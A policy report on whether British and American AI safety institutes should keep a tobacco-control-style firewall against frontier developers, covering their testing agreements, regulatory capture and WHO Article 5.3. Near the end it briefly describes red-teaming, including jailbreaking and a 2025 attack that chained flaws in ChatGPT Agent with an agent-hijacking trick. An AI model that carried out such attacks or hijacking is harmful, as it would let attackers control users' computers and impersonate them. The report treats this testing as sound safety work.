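# Should Government AI Safety Institutes Keep a Firewall Between Themselves and Frontier Developers?

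## Government AI safety institutes, their agreements with developers, and what a firewall means

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test the most capable AI models, known as "frontier" models, and study the risks they pose. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, a small unit of the Commerce Department that has had three names since 2023. Only a few developers can build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An institute must obtain a model from its developer to test it before public release, and so far institutes have done so by agreement and not by legal right.

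A public body may struggle to judge companies whose goodwill it relies on. The most direct response to this problem comes from tobacco control, where a World Health Organization treaty requires governments to protect their health policy from the tobacco industry. A firewall is a set of rules of this kind, which bar or narrowly limit contact, money, staff movement and joint work between a public body and an industry. Whether AI safety institutes need one depends first on what kind of bodies they are and what agreements they have signed with developers.

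### The two institutes and their legal position

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a written statement to Parliament explaining the change, Kyle (2025) described a team working on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Free speech and bias stayed with other parts of the department. Kyle also promised that the institute would test models from any country, open or closed. Anyone can download an open model's files, so a tester needs nobody's permission to study it.

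The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its stated remit covers testing models, developing safeguards, advising ministers and sharing findings with allied governments, but includes no power to demand a model, delay a release or fine a company. Its website lists "priority access to top models" as one reason to work there, but the institute keeps that access only as long as developers consent. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might keep new models from the institute after a request from Washington. The Trump administration has since dropped that request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

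The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after an executive order of October 2023. NIST, the federal measurement agency, writes standards and runs laboratories but does not regulate. The Trump administration renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. This report calls it the US institute throughout. It has no permanent head. It runs on $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

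The closest thing American testing has to a legal basis is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, as Mingyan Liu explains in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies build a classified benchmark of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. The government then asks developers that have chosen to take part to make those models available for up to 30 days before their first release to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. Trump also expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

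The US administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had not released the text by 10 September. At that point, outsiders could not check what developers had been asked to do or whether they had done it.

### What the agreements contain

The first American agreements date from 29 August 2024, and the main public account of them is NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how two parties mean to cooperate. The companies give the institute access to "major new models" before and after release. The institute's experts work with each company on research into how to measure capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute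 also gives the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, and it planned to prepare this feedback with the British institute.

Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described these memoranda as not legally binding. Jackson contrasted them, since breaking one carries no penalty, with a California AI safety bill then on its way to the governor, which would penalise developers for violations. NIST's announcement does not define a major model, give a number of days, set terms on secrecy or specify who decides what the public learns.

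In May 2026 the US institute also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in updated form (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The terms in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* go further than those of 2024. Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some work can be done in classified settings. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

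In return, the developers get information, help with "voluntary product improvements", and a main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial AI, a role Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given the institute. The announcement does not cover whether the agreements are binding or how they handle confidentiality and publication.

Britain has been more open about its agreements. DSIT published the text of three memoranda with developers, all voluntary and not legally binding. Each covers the testing of dangerous capabilities along with much other business.

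The earliest, from February, is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Under it, Anthropic continues its research with the institute on capabilities and security risks, explores with the government how AI tools might help citizens find public services, and offers data on how people use its models across the economy. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, is looser still. Cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. It may also include OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones, part of the government's plan for AI infrastructure, and the use of AI in justice, defence and education.

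Google DeepMind made the firmest commitment. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in December for 36 months, the company provides the institute with "priority technical access to its frontier models" and fuller information about emerging risks. The memorandum also covers a possible "Gemini for Government" offer to departments (Gemini is Google's family of models), a version of Gemini built around England's national curriculum, and early access for British scientists to the company's research tools. Neither side pays the other. Under the procurement clause, taking part will neither help nor harm Google in any later competition for contracts, and neither side intends to create an organisational conflict of interest.

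That clause addresses the crude worry that a company could trade access to its models for contracts, but it does little about a subtler one. A single secretary of state signed for both the testing of Google's models and their use in public services, so a minister who falls out with the company over a test result also falls out with a partner in the schools programme. That could weigh on a decision even if nobody breaks a procurement rule. None of the three texts covers how long before release the institute gets a model, how much of it the testers can see, or who controls the report.

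On the same day in December, the institute and Google DeepMind announced a separate memorandum on research. Writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) said that it would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the two teams would publish together. They named three subjects for research, which were ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, models that follow instructions correctly but still damage a user's wellbeing, and effects on the economy. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a "two-way collaboration" and lists the first and third subjects among the initial areas of work. Neither announcement reproduces the memorandum or states whether it is binding, how long it lasts or how joint papers are approved. Unlike a testing agreement, under which the institute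 examines the company's product, this agreement makes the two co-authors, and both must agree to a joint paper.

### One test, from the offer of access to publication

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, went through an early version of the process. Anthropic shared the model with the UK institute before release, and the institute tested it and passed the results to its American counterpart under a memorandum between the two governments. Anthropic then mentioned this in a blog post, which MeriTalk quoted. The developer made more of the decisions in this process than the institute did.

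Anthropic first had to decide whether to offer the model for testing. Having decided to offer it, the company could also choose the date, which largely determines what testers can do. Testers who receive a model a month before launch can look for problems, report them and check the fixes, but with only a few days they can do little more than run the tests they already have. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 are the most the government will ask for, so the order doesn't guarantee testers any minimum time.

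Access also varies in depth. A tester might get only the version that customers will use, which has safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Testing that version shows how well the safeguards hold, but much less about what the model could do for someone who got round them, so the US institute wants versions with the safeguards off. NIST said that developers "frequently" remove safeguards for testing, but the developer chooses the exceptions. Testers could also be given more intrusive access, such as to the model's unedited reasoning or the files that make it up.

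The institute picks the tasks, runs them and scores the answers, but the terms on which it received the model can limit whom it tells about the results. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, those told included the American institute. Confidentiality terms could restrict sharing further, but the parties have not published such terms, so outsiders cannot tell how restrictive they were in any given case.

Institutes report their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix. This can work well. In 2025 the American and British institutes found security weaknesses in systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies made improvements as a result (NIST, 2025). The developer also decides whether to release the model. An institute that thinks a model is unsafe can tell the developer, its own minister and perhaps the public, but it cannot stop the launch.

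The public terms give the least detail about publication, the last stage. They don't specify whether a developer reads the institute's draft or can ask for cuts or delay. There are good reasons to let a developer read it, since a report might contain trade secrets or a working method for defeating a safeguard that millions of people rely on. But a company that can withhold its next model can use that power to influence the report on its last one, even without a formal veto. In the 2025 case, NIST directed readers to the companies' own blog posts for details of the repairs, so the developers wrote much of the public account of their own weaknesses.

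### Conflict of interest, dependence and capture

People who worry about these arrangements tend to use three terms as if they meant the same thing. A conflict of interest is a secondary interest, such as shares or a hoped-for job, that could sway someone's official judgement. Dependence means that a public body needs something the industry can withhold: access, money or staff. Regulatory capture is the outcome that the other two may lead to, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. (The term is a little loose for institutes that do not regulate, but the danger carries over.)

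Suppose a tester finds, ten days before launch, that a new model can guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's computers. If she owns shares in the developer, she has a conflict of interest, even if her report is harsh. If she owns no shares, but her institute will have no models to test next year unless this developer supplies them, the institute is dependent, though her report may still be honest. Capture begins when the institute softens the finding, holds it until after the launch, or quietly stops running that kind of test because doing so suits the company.

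Each condition can exist without the others, and the remedies differ. Selling the shares removes the conflict of interest but not the dependence. A law that guaranteed access would end one kind of dependence.

Capture can also happen without a bargain or a threat, through a shared outlook and social ties. Suppose a government tester spent five years at the company whose models she now tests. Her friends work there, and she shares their view of which dangers are serious and which worry only people who don't understand the technology. She never suppresses a finding, but she doesn't think to run a test that an outsider would have run. This form, sometimes called cultural capture, is the hardest to detect, because everyone involved is sincere and the evidence would consist of tests that nobody ran. It is also easy to allege without proof. Two groups of experts may agree because one has absorbed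 the other's assumptions, or because both have looked at the same facts and are right.

An official inquiry into conflicts of interest can be narrow. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who launched the UK institute, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the official advice on the appointment, records one meeting with the company while he was in office, at a roundtable in May 2023, and finds "no suggestion" that he took any decision in expectation of the job. That finding concerns only Sunak's own conflict of interest and leaves open whether the institute came to depend on Anthropic, or whether ministers and AI executives had come to think alike.

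### Six rules that make up a firewall

In practice, a firewall between a safety institute and frontier developers is a set of rules on six matters, and a government could adopt any of them without the rest.

Contact with developers is the most obvious thing for a firewall to restrict. A contact rule sets who may meet whom, for what purpose and on what record. A strict one permits only the meetings that the institute's work requires and makes the minutes public. The American institute, by contrast, currently serves as industry's point of contact. A contact rule also has the largest drawback, because an institute that may not deal with developers cannot test their unreleased models unless it has a legal right of access. It could still study released models, including open ones. The UK institute has compared the cyber skills of two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed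 frontier models, and found that they perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Such work is useful, but it can begin only after a model is released.

A money rule would forbid the institute to take funding, gifts or free computing power from developers. Both institutes are publicly funded, so this looks like the easiest rule to adopt. But it would not stop a developer from lobbying for the budget of the body that tests it, since no money passes from the company to the institute. OpenAI, for example, has urged American policymakers to give the US institute more money and support, the Associated Press reported. The rule would also miss a host department's commercial dealings with the same companies.

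Rules on staff cover shareholdings, secondments and job moves between a public body and the industry it oversees. Typical rules require staff to sell shares, bar them from working on a former employer's products, or make them wait before taking an industry job. The UK institute advertises that its technical staff of more than 100 includes senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director of the US institute in spring 2026 and left after four days, reportedly pushed out. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them learned at a developer, so a strict rule would deprive the institutes of some of the skill that makes their findings valuable.

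A firewall has to account for information moving in both directions. The institute wants details of the model, its safeguards and its release date. The developer would like to see the test questions, but if it saw them in advance it could train its model to pass. A one-way rule would let the institute receive information from the developer and withhold the questions until testing was over. The rule would still have to let the institute report weaknesses privately, because the repairs of 2025 depended on such reports.

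Under a strict publication rule, the institute alone would decide what to publish and when, and the developer would get at most a short period to point out trade secrets or hazardous detail. Such a rule binds only the company. The US institute has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its reports on how safely particular systems performed. If the decision to stop came from inside the government, a firewall against developers would not have prevented it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) did invite public comment in late November on draft guidance from the institute, but that guidance covers how to run a test and doesn't report how any model performed.

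The last rule is that testers find out what a model can do, other officials decide what to do about it, and nobody whose job is to promote the industry directs the tests. Neither country follows this rule. The UK institute is part of the department that negotiates AI partnerships to promote growth. In the United States, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. A source there blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the institute's leaders closer to AI decisions. Critics told the Associated Press that politics might influence the findings, or that officials might tone them down to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

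Liu raises a related objection to Executive Order 14409. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

### The four positions

Supporters of a firewall would adopt most or all of these rules strictly, following the model of tobacco control, and would accept that the institutes may see less of what developers are building. Supporters of close partnership reply that only people who work alongside developers can understand frontier models in time to make them safer, and that voluntary cooperation has already given the institutes access and led to fixes. A third camp would allow contact under strict rules on disclosure, money and conflicts of interest, much as the World Health Organization deals with companies other than tobacco and arms makers. A fourth camp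 thinks the problem is that testers have to ask developers for access, and wants to give testers a legal right to it and a separate regulator the power to act on what they find.

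## The case for a firewall on the tobacco-control model

Supporters of a firewall argue that industry influence works mostly through ordinary cooperation, such as a joint research project or a helpful briefing, so their case does not depend on proving bribery. Each instance is easy to defend, but they say the harm builds up slowly as officials come to rely on the industry's explanations of its own product. Tobacco campaigners therefore treat partnership itself as an industry tactic. The campaign group Corporate Accountability (2015) listed partnerships with governments, alongside junk science and closed-door lobbying, among the ways tobacco companies protect their profits.

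On this view, honest officials are not enough protection. Under WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which explain how to apply the tobacco treaty's firewall clause, a gift or research grant from a tobacco company creates a conflict of interest even if nobody promises a favour in return. Companies can also influence officials by giving them useful information. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, an interview study of American AI policy by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports an example from a former congressional staffer. A cryptocurrency exchange hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime and sent them to a congressional hearing, where they mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited their employer. A listener who knew less than they did would have struggled to tell the two apart.

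Disclosure is not enough either. Publishing an official's diary lets the public see that a meeting took place, but it doesn't change what the official came away believing. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency requirements alone could curb industry influence, and many saw no workable remedy for cultural capture. Supporters of a firewall conclude that if rules can't undo the effects of years of close contact, they should limit the contact.

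*Corporations and Regulators* (Albino, Hu and Bar-Yam, 2013) models capture as a game between a company and its regulator, and predicts it wherever both sides gain. Strict separation is first in its list of remedies, ahead of independent research by regulators and greater transparency. A safety institute and a developer both gain from working together, because the institute gets models to test and the developer can tell customers that a government tested its product. But honest cooperation also benefits both sides, so the model is better for identifying where capture could happen than for proving that it has. Frontier AI meets all the conditions that the legal article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists as making capture more likely, including fast innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands.

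### What Article 5.3 requires

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control came into force in 2005 and had 183 parties by March 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026). Article 5.3, a single binding sentence, requires governments to protect the setting and carrying out of tobacco policy from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. The details are in guidelines that the parties adopted in November 2008, which governments are encouraged to follow as far as their own law allows.

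The guidelines start from the premise of a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. That premise rests partly on the product, which is addictive and lethal, and partly on the companies' conduct. An expert committee that studied industry documents found that the companies had worked for years "with the express intention of subverting the role of governments". The rest of the guidelines follows from this premise, but whether AI developers resemble tobacco companies in product or conduct is a separate question.

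Governments should deal with the tobacco industry only when, and only to the extent, strictly necessary to regulate it. This standard allows a health ministry to demand sales figures from a cigarette maker or explain a new labelling rule to it, but not to plan a campaign against teenage smoking with the company. Any contact should take place in public where possible, for instance at a hearing, and officials should disclose the records. They should also avoid appearing to be the industry's partners, and correct that impression if a company creates it.

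Recommendation 3 matters most for AI. Under it, governments should reject partnerships with the tobacco industry, "non-binding or non-enforceable agreements", and any other voluntary arrangement. They should also refuse the industry's help in writing legislation and any voluntary code it drafts as a substitute for enforceable law. The worry is that a company's promise can reduce the pressure for a law, even though the company can later break the promise.

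Officials must declare and sell any direct interests in the tobacco industry, and must not accept gifts or services from it. Nobody on a tobacco company's payroll may sit on a body that sets health policy. But the rules do allow people to move between industry and government. A former tobacco employee can take a public post after declaring the old job, and an official who plans to join the industry must inform the institution.

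Governments should give tobacco companies no incentives or special tax exemptions. They should refuse contributions from the industry unless a law, a legal settlement or a binding agreement requires them. A government that owns a tobacco company should keep the people who manage it away from tobacco policy.

### How the British government applies it

Britain has turned these principles into working procedures. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Guidance for government engagement with the tobacco industry*, updated on 11 February 2025, is for officials throughout government, including local authorities. Its definition of the industry includes lobbyists, as well as trade bodies that take tobacco money.

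An official considering a meeting with a tobacco company first works through a list of questions, such as who is paying for the meeting and how to avoid informal conversation around it. If the meeting goes ahead, it follows a fixed agenda. The chair opens by reminding everyone of Article 5.3 and stops the meeting if anyone breaches it. Officials then publish the minutes and any letters to and from the company, with redactions under freedom of information law. They may not attend industry conferences or accept voluntary funding.

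The Department of Health and Social Care also works through seven scenarios. An official should refuse to discuss a company's offer to fund services that help people stop smoking, even though the money might do some good. An official who is invited by a vaping company and cannot tell whether a tobacco company owns it should ask the tobacco control team first. In a procurement outside public health, a supplier partly owned by a tobacco company may still bid, but officials must record any conflict of interest and protect policy from interference. Tobacco companies may also respond to public consultations if they declare their links.

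Britain's tobacco firewall allows regulation, consultation and even some commerce, but it rules out voluntary cooperation on policy. The technology department signed a non-binding agreement with Anthropic in the same month that the health department restated its refusal to sign such agreements with tobacco companies.

### Who designs the test

Articles 9 and 10 of the treaty cover testing tobacco products and disclosing their contents, so they come closest to the work of an AI safety institute. The treaty's members adopted guidelines on the two articles in 2010 and labelled them "partial" because, as WHO (2023) explained, some parts were incomplete. The section on emissions was left blank.

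The existing parts of WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2017) make disclosure compulsory. Manufacturers should report the ingredients of every brand, with quantities, and notify the authorities whenever they change a recipe. They should also report design features, such as filter holes, and provide the laboratory report for any feature they have tested. Companies cannot withhold this information from the government as confidential, but officials must protect genuine secrets from leaks. Governments checking whether products comply should use their own laboratory or one that the industry does not own or control, directly or indirectly. WHO also bars any laboratory wholly or partly owned by a tobacco company from its own testing network.

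The guidelines include options for making the industry pay for this, through tobacco taxes, licence fees or an annual surveillance charge. A tobacco-style firewall therefore forbids voluntary gifts but allows compulsory fees, because a company cannot withdraw a fee when it dislikes a result.

An independent laboratory can still get a misleading answer if the industry has shaped the test. For decades, tobacco regulators have measured tar and nicotine with a machine that puffs on a cigarette in a standard way, under rules from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In *Whose standard is it, anyway?*, Bialous and Yach searched internal tobacco company documents released through litigation. They found that the industry, working through a research body called CORESTA, played a major role in producing the evidence for ISO's tobacco standards and in proposing the standards. They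 concluded that the standards were inadequate as a guide for regulation.

The method can understate what smokers inhale. Many filters have a ring of tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. The machine leaves these holes open, but smokers cover many of them with their fingers and lips. The machine also puffs gently. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, a study of cigarettes sold in Australia, used two machine settings. At the ISO setting, the machine took a 35-millilitre puff every minute. At a more intense setting, with the holes blocked, it took 55 millilitres every half-minute, about three times as much per minute. A manufacturer could therefore add ventilation to lower the reading by much more than it lowered what a smoker inhaled, and sell the cigarettes as "light" or "mild".

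Public health bodies went along with this in good faith. An Australian cancer charity built a lasting system for measuring and publicising tar yields, hoping to push companies towards less harmful cigarettes. The companies first tried to block the scheme and later appeared to cooperate.

The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, repeated the tests in 2018 with the holes covered. Dutch News' *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022) reported tar at up to 26 times the "official norm", while NL Times' *Cigarette sales do not comply with Dutch law* (2022) reported 2 to 20 times the allowable amount for harmful substances in general. The top figures probably compare each brand with its own result on the standard test. They can hardly refer to the European Union's legal limit for tar, which is 10 milligrams per cigarette, because 26 times that would be more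 than a quarter of a gram. Either way, the standard test badly understated what smokers inhale.

The method has been hard to replace. In 2018, a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the country's product safety authority to ensure that filter cigarettes met EU limits. The authority refused, and the foundation went to court. In 2022, judges in Rotterdam gave the authority six weeks to start enforcing the limits properly. During the appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the foundation could not rely on any method other than ISO's to have the cigarettes withdrawn. Génération Sans Tabac's *Cigarette emissions* dates that ruling to 21 April 2026. The case now goes back to a Dutch appeals tribunal, according to a campaigners' account, TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?*

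A government agency, the US Federal Trade Commission, set the first standard for the smoking machine in 1966, and CORESTA's method of a few years later was similar in many ways, so the industry does not deserve all the blame. Regulators can choose a poor test without industry's help. But once an industry has designed its products around a test and the law has adopted it, replacing it can take decades. Supporters of a firewall would apply this lesson to the American agreements of 2024, under which developers and the US institute study together how to measure a model's risks. If a developer helps choose the measure, a model may do well on it for reasons that have little to do with safety in ordinary use.

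### How well Article 5.3 has worked

Nearly every government has accepted the duty in Article 5.3, but many carry it out poorly. In *Norms, rules and policy tools*, Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues (2022) described earlier research as showing "fragmented and inconsistent compliance". They then studied Ethiopia, Uganda and India, which had all adopted measures to apply the article, through 115 interviews with officials, campaigners and researchers.

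They distinguished between the principles a government accepts, the rules it writes down, and the tools that put those rules into practice, such as a code of conduct. All three countries had accepted the principle that tobacco policy needs protection and had written rules to limit contact and avoid conflicts of interest. The countries had fewer tools: all had some means of making meetings public, but only India had a code of conduct for officials or guidance on which meetings counted as necessary. Only Uganda restricted preferential treatment of the industry. Ethiopia, which adopted its law while negotiating with Japan Tobacco International over the sale of its state tobacco monopoly, had no rule against partnerships with the industry.

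The main weakness lay outside health ministries. Health officials knew and supported the rule. Officials in trade, finance and customs often agreed that the industry's interests conflicted with public health, but few knew that this was supposed to change how they worked. "I don't know that article – there are so many articles we deal with," one told the researchers. An official in Ethiopia's revenue and customs authority wanted to cooperate with tobacco companies against smuggling. A Ugandan trade official acknowledged the conflict of interest and added that "you have to support the economy".

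The treaty's members have been trying to close this gap for years. Tobacco Tactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies* records that they urged governments in 2014 to raise awareness in every part of government, in 2016 to inform departments outside health of their obligations, and in 2018 to require all relevant sectors to comply. The 2024 Panama Declaration again stressed the need for consistent policy across government. This repetition strongly suggests that governments have not been doing what members asked.

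Other decisions concern ways of getting around the rule. In 2016 members urged governments not to consider industry help with systems for tracking tobacco products unless strictly necessary. In 2018 they encouraged governments to watch for tobacco money that reaches research institutions through third parties. They also asked each country to state that it had followed Article 5.3 in choosing its delegates to treaty meetings.

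Ralston and colleagues studied awareness and written rules in three countries, recruiting some interviewees on the recommendation of others. They did not measure whether the rules reduced industry influence or smoking. Their findings show that a firewall is hard to maintain across a whole government, but not how much it achieves when officials follow it. For AI, the findings suggest that a rule binding only the safety institute would miss much of the problem if the rest of its department kept negotiating partnerships with developers.

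### Two studies of capture in AI policy

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to apply this way of thinking to AI. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports of industry influence, and they also drew on studies of other industries, including tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups, ranging from lobbying and job moves to "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety but does little to improve it.

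The researchers then looked for the mechanisms in 100 news articles. They took 25 from a set the experts had collected. They filtered nearly 25,000 search results to get the other 75, which were Reuters stories from around the time of three global AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles had none. The most common groups were attempts to shape public debate and evasion of existing law. About half the articles also contained a justification for the industry's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* presents the result as evidence that AI companies use techniques similar to those of "Big Tobacco, Big Pharma and Big Oil".

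The total of 249 is shaky. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. That procedure is reasonable, but the initial disagreement suggests that another pair of readers might have reached quite a different total. The results also depended on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' own set and 3% of the Reuters stories.

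The definition of capture is also very wide. A company that ignores copyright law counts as an instance, even if it has not influenced any official. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms change policy. Their list of mechanisms is a useful guide to what to look for, but it is weaker support for their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

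Wei and colleagues defined capture more strictly, as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so successful lobbying for a good policy doesn't count. In January and February 2024 they conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the experts a table of ways industry can exert influence and asked which mattered most.

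Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It includes persuading officials that safety rules would mean losing a race with China and, less visibly, choosing the metrics by which officials judge a system. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information, usually by withholding details of how a model works, in 9. Officials' deference to people with technical or social standing came up in 7. One expert on the revolving door compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible specialists worked outside the industry.

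Yet most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was captured, and Wei and colleagues warned readers against concluding that it was. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers set aside how industry influence might help the public. They also considered some industry participation desirable because it gives regulators expertise. They proposed more technical staff in government, independent funding, better access for civil society and stricter ethics rules, measures that fall short of a firewall.

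Neither study examined how a safety institute tests a model, and the interviews took place before the US institute signed its first agreements with developers. The studies do give supporters of a firewall a plausible account of how influence would work. Agenda-setting and control of information are also hard to stop with a register of meetings.

### The firewall as rules for an AI institute

Each of the six parts of a firewall has a counterpart in tobacco control.

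| Matter | In tobacco control | For an AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Officials meet companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and publish the minutes. | Staff meet developers only to obtain a model, run a test or report a result, and publish the minutes. |
| Money | Governments refuse voluntary funding, gifts and services, but may charge compulsory fees. | The institute refuses grants and free computing power, but may receive the proceeds of a levy set by law. |
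| Staff | Officials sell their holdings, declare past industry jobs and give notice of future ones. | Testers do the same for developers, and no developer's employee sits on the institute's advisory bodies. |
| Information | Companies must disclose contents, design features and test results to the government. | Developers must supply models, internal test results and notice of changes. The institute writes its own tests and keeps the questions. |
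| Publication | Governments tell the public about toxic contents and publish their letters to and from companies. | The institute decides what to publish. Developers may only point out trade secrets or hazardous detail. |
| Separation of roles | Officials who manage a state tobacco company stay out of tobacco policy. | Officials who promote AI investment do not direct tests, and a separate body acts on the results. |

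The staff rule would let the UK institute keep staff it recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, provided they declared their old jobs and sold any shares. A stricter version that banned them from testing a former employer's models would go beyond the tobacco guidelines. The information rule would be harder to adopt because it would require a law. Tobacco regulators can test products more easily, since anyone can buy a packet of cigarettes and send it to a laboratory.

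The tobacco guidelines' contact rule makes an exception for contact for the purpose of regulation, but the AI institutes do not regulate, so the exception, read literally, would not cover them. A government that adopted the rule would have to count safety testing as a form of regulation or give its institute a regulatory task.

Even with that concession, a tobacco-style rule would forbid almost every agreement now in place. The British government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all voluntary and non-binding, and the rule would prohibit them for that reason alone. Several of their provisions would also break it. Helping OpenAI take part in AI Growth Zones could count as preferential treatment, and a version of Gemini built around the national curriculum would be a partnership in public education. A department could perhaps still buy Gemini through an ordinary tender,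 as the tobacco guidance allows for suppliers with tobacco links. The rule would forbid the UK institute's separate research agreement with Google DeepMind even if it were binding, because joint authorship is a partnership.

In the United States, the rule would end the 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, including their updated versions. It would also prohibit the 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, whether or not they are binding, because they involve joint research and help with "voluntary product improvements". The US institute could no longer serve as the industry's main point of contact in government. The rule would also prohibit the testing scheme under Executive Order 14409, since developers choose whether to join it.

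The institutes could study released models and continue sharing results with each other. Just as a health official can explain a packaging rule to a cigarette maker, they could warn a developer about a security flaw, then publish the correspondence once the flaw was fixed. They could also consult the industry on draft testing standards if respondents declared their interests.

Supporters of a firewall accept the loss of pre-release testing because they doubt that legislators will act while the voluntary system continues. A minister who can point to a signed memorandum and a list of completed tests has less reason to spend time on a bill, and developers have less reason to fear one. If supporters are right, the institutes' current early access is delaying a law that would secure it. The tobacco guidelines reflect the same distrust of voluntary codes.

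## The case for close testing partnerships

Supporters of close partnership think institutes should not give up pre-release testing in the hope of a better law. A developer can release several frontier models in the time a legislature takes to pass one bill, and without that testing no outsider would have examined any of them first. An institute behind a firewall would get each model at the same time as the public, including criminals, and only with the safeguards on.

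An institute without a close testing partnership would not see some models at all. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release in 2026, the UK institute was the only body outside the United States given access to assess its safety, according to an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. The institute published an evaluation within a week.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, made the government's case in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the uncorrected transcript of a February hearing. Baroness Chakrabarti said that Britain doesn't require prior approval for AI as it does for medicines. Narayan replied that regulators mostly check compliance after release, as they do with other technologies, and that the institute adds to this by assessing models before release and helping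 developers reduce the risks. Chi Onwurah, an MP, asked about putting the institute on a statutory footing. Narayan called its access to unreleased models "unparalleled globally" and saw no reason to change its design, but promised to keep the question under review.

### What testers can learn at each level of access

Anyone can test the public product by trying to jailbreak it, which means finding a prompt that gets the model to break its safety rules, and measuring how much work that takes. Unlike a developer's written assurances, these tests show what an ordinary criminal could do.

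Skilled testers can find serious flaws in a public product. In 2025 the US institute examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the testers found two new flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. At first the testers thought other protections made the flaws useless. Then they combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. They did much of this work on the released product, although early access had helped them understand how the system was built.

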